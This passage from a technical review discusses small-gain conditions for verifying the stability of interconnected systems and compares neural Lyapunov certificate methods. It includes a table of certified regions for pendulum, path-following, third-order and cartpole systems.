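With V₁ = |x₁| and V₂ = |x₂|, the change in V₁ is at most −0.1V₁ + |a|V₂, and the change in V₂ is at most −0.1V₂ + |b|V₁. Some weighted sum of V₁ and V₂ decreases at every step if |a||b| < 0.01. This is a small-gain condition, meaning that the influence around the loop must be weaker than the subsystems' own tendency to settle.

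In a ring of a hundred such subsystems, each influenced only by the next, every inequality involves two variables. The verifier needs a hundred two-dimensional checks instead of a single check in a hundred dimensions. If the subsystems are identical, one two-dimensional check is enough.

However, small-gain conditions reject some stable systems because they don't account for the sign of the coupling. With a = 0.2 and b = −0.2, the product |a||b| is 0.04 and the condition fails. But the two influences partly cancel, and the distance from the origin shrinks by about 8% at every step.

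*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) applies this approach to neural networks. It requires an inequality of this type for each subsystem and a small-gain condition on the coupling strengths. An engineer can reuse the certificate for another interconnected system, without training or verifying again, if its subsystems can be matched one-to-one with subsystems of the verified system that have the same dynamics and the same pattern of neighbours.

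Other recent methods use the same principle, but not yet for neural Lyapunov functions:

- *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) constructs a Lyapunov function for each subsystem from data and combines them under a small-gain condition. Its cost grows linearly with the number of subsystems, but the dynamics must be polynomial. The paper also criticises an earlier neural method for requiring a symmetric network structure and a separate check by a solver such as dReal.
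- *Small-gain analysis of exponential incremental input/output-to-state stability for large-scale distributed systems* (2026) solves matrix inequalities whose number and size depend only on the individual subsystems. If there are finitely many types of subsystem, a finite number of inequalities covers even an infinite network. The property it proves is detectability, which concerns whether measurements reveal the state.
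- *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) builds the coupling condition into the loss of each subsystem's neural network. For N one-dimensional subsystems with symmetric coupling, the condition reduces to N inequalities between numbers. The networks prove that the system avoids unsafe states, not that it returns to rest.

### Do constrained networks certify smaller regions?

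All these constraints may exclude the functions with the largest certified regions. The pendulum results support this, since the certified region was 14 percentage points smaller with spectral normalisation than with sandwich layers, which are less strict.

However, a network without such constraints may be too hard to verify at all. Wei and colleagues compared their regions with those of the LQR controller and of Chang, Roohi and Gao's 2019 method, which does not limit the Lipschitz constant. The figures are shares of the state space:

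| System | LQR | Chang, Roohi and Gao | Wei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 23.3% | 28.6% | 71.9% |
| Path following | 50.6% | 44.1% | 62.1% |
| Third-order system | 0.12% | 2.6% | 39.8% |
| Cartpole | 0.19% | training did not converge | 5.4% |

The constrained networks had larger certified regions in every case. But the methods also differ in their training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the Lipschitz bound. Wei and colleagues don't report training the same network with and without the bound, which would isolate it. Adding layers to the constrained networks made little difference to the size of their certified regions. Going from two layers to four raised the cartpole's certified share only from 5.36% to 5.43%, while checking the decrease condition took six times as long.

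Geometry partly explains the small shares in higher dimensions. For a ring of coupled one-dimensional systems, Wei and colleagues' certified share fell from 87% with two variables to 0.85% with eight. The share of a cube's volume filled by the largest ball that fits inside it also falls, from 79% in two dimensions to 1.6% in eight.

Shi and colleagues' results also weaken the objection, because their regions grew while verification became faster. But some of the growth may come from their loss term for region size, which differs from Yang and colleagues'.

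The best evidence for the objection comes from Li and colleagues, who do not constrain the Lipschitz constant and report regions 5 to 150,000 times as large as those of the methods they compare against. They attribute the small regions in earlier work mainly to how the training states and training box were chosen. Their method samples states inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and enlarges the box to include simulated trajectories that return to rest. Their cartpole region is about five times as wide in each direction as the one Wei and colleagues certified for a different cartpole, but took far longer to verify.
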